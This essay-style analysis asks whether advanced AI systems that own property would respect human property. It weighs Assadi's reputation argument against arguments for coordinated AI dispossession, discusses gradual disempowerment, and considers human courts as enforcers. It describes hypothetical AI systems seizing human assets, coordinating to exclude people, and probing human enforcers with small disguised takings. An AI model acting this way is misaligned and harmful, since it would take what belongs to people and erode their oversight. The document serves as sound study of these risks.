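Writers disagree mainly about whether AI systems would treat human property separately. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan summarised Assadi's starting point: very smart AI systems will want some sort of property rights. Many critics could accept that, but they dispute the inference that those rights would extend to people.

Assadi supports that step with the example of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to remove every right Alaskans have, and would easily win a civil war. They don't, partly out of affection for Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the bigger reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse. He expects AI systems that own property to reason about people in the same way.

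*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues, to the contrary, that two AI systems could agree on which things belong to which system without assigning anything to people, who could not put up much resistance. A man who takes eggs from the hens in his barn does not get a reputation as a thief, and his neighbours go on trading with him. AI systems could regard taking from people in the same way.

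Alaska is a weak comparison because it is one of fifty similar states. If Alaskans could lose their rights, so could the people of Wyoming. Humans would be a distinct class of owner, so seizing their property need not threaten anyone else. Similarly, Griffiths found that governments more readily let a region secede when it is of a unique administrative type, because other regions can't cite it as a precedent.

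Assadi uses the history of conquest to show that complete dispossession is rarer than people think. The British in India did not confiscate everything, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. He thinks the United States harmed itself when it expelled the Cherokees, because other Native peoples then had less reason to take American offers seriously, which made later wars worse.

However, that harm arose in dealings with other Native peoples. White Americans went on trusting one another's deeds, including deeds to land that had been Cherokee. For decades, American law also firmly protected property among free white people while treating enslaved people as property. Argentina and Chile kept their treaty while dispossessing the Mapuche. In all these cases, owners had fairly secure property among themselves and took from outsiders, which is the outcome Assadi's critics expect.

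Assadi accepts that taking everything may sometimes benefit those who do it, and gives Tasmania as the most plausible case. The colonists had far better technology, and he writes that they found no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. From this history he guesses that people would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AI systems suddenly confronted them, and safer if many kinds of AI developed gradually inside organisations that also included people. Amazon is much better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but both are subject to the same law, and Amazon does not take his stock.

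Gradual mixing would help people most if it made human and AI property hard to separate. If a pension fund and an AI system each owned half of a company, a rival that seized the fund's half would also harm the AI owner. Assadi thinks legal rights for AI systems would help too, because denying them rights would make "AI against humans" an obvious way to divide into sides. He cites slave revolts such as Haiti's, after which the new ruler ordered the killing of the French in 1804.

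AI systems would need reputation less if they could check one another's intentions directly. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. People could not take part safely, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

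If an AI system could verify that its neighbour robs only people, it would have no reason to fear that neighbour. Assadi's argument therefore holds only if AI systems still have to predict one another's conduct from past behaviour, which he expects them to.

Bostrom's book contains much of the case for expecting dispossession, but he did not predict it. He pointed out that legal penalties cannot restrain a system strong enough to defeat everyone else. He also thought advanced systems might be able to make unbreakable commitments and might settle their conflicts by treaty almost as soon as they emerged. Such a treaty could divide human assets without a fight. But he also described a future in which property rights hold and human wealth keeps growing, although machines own a growing share of the economy.

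The supplement also compares this to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require people to follow the mice's decisions. That arrangement would clearly not last, though it is hard to predict how it would end. The comparison leaves out that human owners, unlike mice, can sign contracts, sue and explain what they want. Young children own property they cannot defend, and they usually keep it because the adults who run the courts care what happens to them. Weak owners can therefore keep their property, but whether they do depends on what more powerful parties want.

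In the long run, AI systems with aims of their own seem more likely to treat human property separately from their own, because every one of them would gain from it. Two problems might delay this. The first system to rob people could not be sure that the others would see people as its only target. The systems would also have to agree on who gets what, and several might want the same power station. They could solve both problems by talking first and letting each system keep what it already operates. Shared reliance on property might therefore protect people for a time, but that protection would be weakest once the systems had learned to make reliable agreements.

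### Keeping the title and losing the influence

People could also lose most of the benefits of ownership without having anything seized. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called a process of this kind gradual disempowerment and argued that it could happen without AI systems conspiring or seeking power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how it works in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces human workers and then human decision-makers. In culture, material made by AI changes what people believe and want, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI comes to run an efficient state with no working means of democratic participation.

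Each change makes it easier for institutions to do without people. A government that gets its taxes from automated companies depends less on its citizens than one that taxes their wages. The share register may stay the same, but AI managers choose the company's projects, AI advisers tell shareholders how to vote, and AI officials draft the law that defines shareholders' rights.

Human shareholders would then resemble the African governments that held recognised title to provinces they barely controlled. The value of their shares would depend on institutions that shareholders no longer ran.

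Owners can also keep secure title to their property and still become unimportant. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares human owners to Europe's landowners during the industrial revolution. Factories brought higher returns than land and were much easier to expand, so industrialists who had started with far less soon overtook the landowners in effective wealth, even where the landowners kept their estates.

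Suppose people own 95 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own 5 per cent, and that human wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and AI wealth by 20 per cent. After thirty years people would be more than four times as rich as before, but their share would have fallen to about 26 per cent and they would have lost control of most companies.

AI systems may not earn higher returns than people. Bostrom thought they might, because they could supply both skill and capital, but he noted that people with fully reliable AI agents could have those agents invest for them and earn the same return. Whether people kept pace would therefore depend on how reliably the agents served them.

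Critics of Kulveit and colleagues have mostly attacked the economic part of their argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages, but finds the case for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated, because some people will by default still own capital that earns a large income. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that companies already serve their shareholders fairly well, even though shareholders have little idea what the companies are doing. The commenter expects AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to their human owners in the same way.

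These replies are strong against the claim that people must become poor, but weaker on whether people would keep their influence. By the first reply's own account, only a small fraction of people would own the capital, and both replies rest on the assumption that company law would go on working for shareholders. Today's managers serve shareholders partly because human judges, regulators and buyers of shares can punish them if they don't. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit criticises economists for similarly assuming that advanced AI will change the numbers in their models but leave the basic structure of the economy in place.

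Jedlička makes the opposite objection, that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although people have often resisted technologies or redirected them. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it down, such as voters demanding limits on AI or workers organising against it.

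He also stresses that people act on what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, their withdrawals make it fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI would soon make human property worthless could cause a political crisis long before any AI system had the power to take that property.

Jedlička is right that a slow decline would give people time to react. But opposition works best while institutions still need the people who oppose them. A strike, for example, can stop a factory only if the factory depends on its workers. Early opposition could change the outcome, but gradual disempowerment may be dangerous mainly because each step gives people too little reason to act at the time.

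### Human institutions as the enforcer

Human courts, regulators and armies might protect human property as an outside power can protect borders. People would have a very strong motive because the losses would be their own. If each of the three AI systems could take 3 units a year from them, they could lose 9 units a year. With a δ of 0.9, preventing this would be worth up to 8.1 units to them under Hintson and Schultz's condition for an enforcer.

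The harder condition to meet is that the enforcer must be able to stop or reverse a seizure. At present people own the computers that AI systems run on, staff the courts and can cut off the power. The great powers that kept order in Europe after 1947 were much stronger than the states they restrained. Human institutions, however, would be trying to restrain systems that were becoming more capable every year, so intervening would become harder and less likely to succeed.

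They would also come to depend on AI for enforcement. A court that uses AI to trace stolen assets, or a police force that uses it to find hidden computers, can enforce the law against AI systems only if its own systems are loyal. Bostrom considered a purpose-built agency strong enough to enforce treaties against any party. He observed that everyone would have to trust it, and that it would in effect rule the world.

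Salib and Goldstein do not think property rights for AI systems would be enough to keep the peace. They also explore legal duties that would bind the systems directly, though someone would still have to enforce those duties.

Enforcement would also have to be credible. In the model, an enforcer that fails to act even once loses its power to deter, so AI systems could test human institutions with small takings. Some might be hard to recognise as takings, such as a management fee that rises every year or a contract that no human has read, and regulators would have to decide whether each one was ordinary business or a breach.

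Nobody knows how long human enforcement would last. Bostrom passes on a warning from the researcher Carl Shulman about the difference in speed between people and digital systems. If events among AI systems unfold a thousand times faster than in human life, a person who hopes to live another fifty years is relying on 50,000 years of political stability among those systems. If each of those years carried even a 0.01 per cent chance of a disastrous upheaval, the chance of avoiding one throughout would be less than 1 per cent.

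That calculation may exaggerate the danger, because AI systems need power stations and chip factories, which people can inspect and which take years to build however fast the systems think. People could keep enforcing the allocation as long as they controlled enough of these facilities to stop a seizure without help from the systems they were policing.
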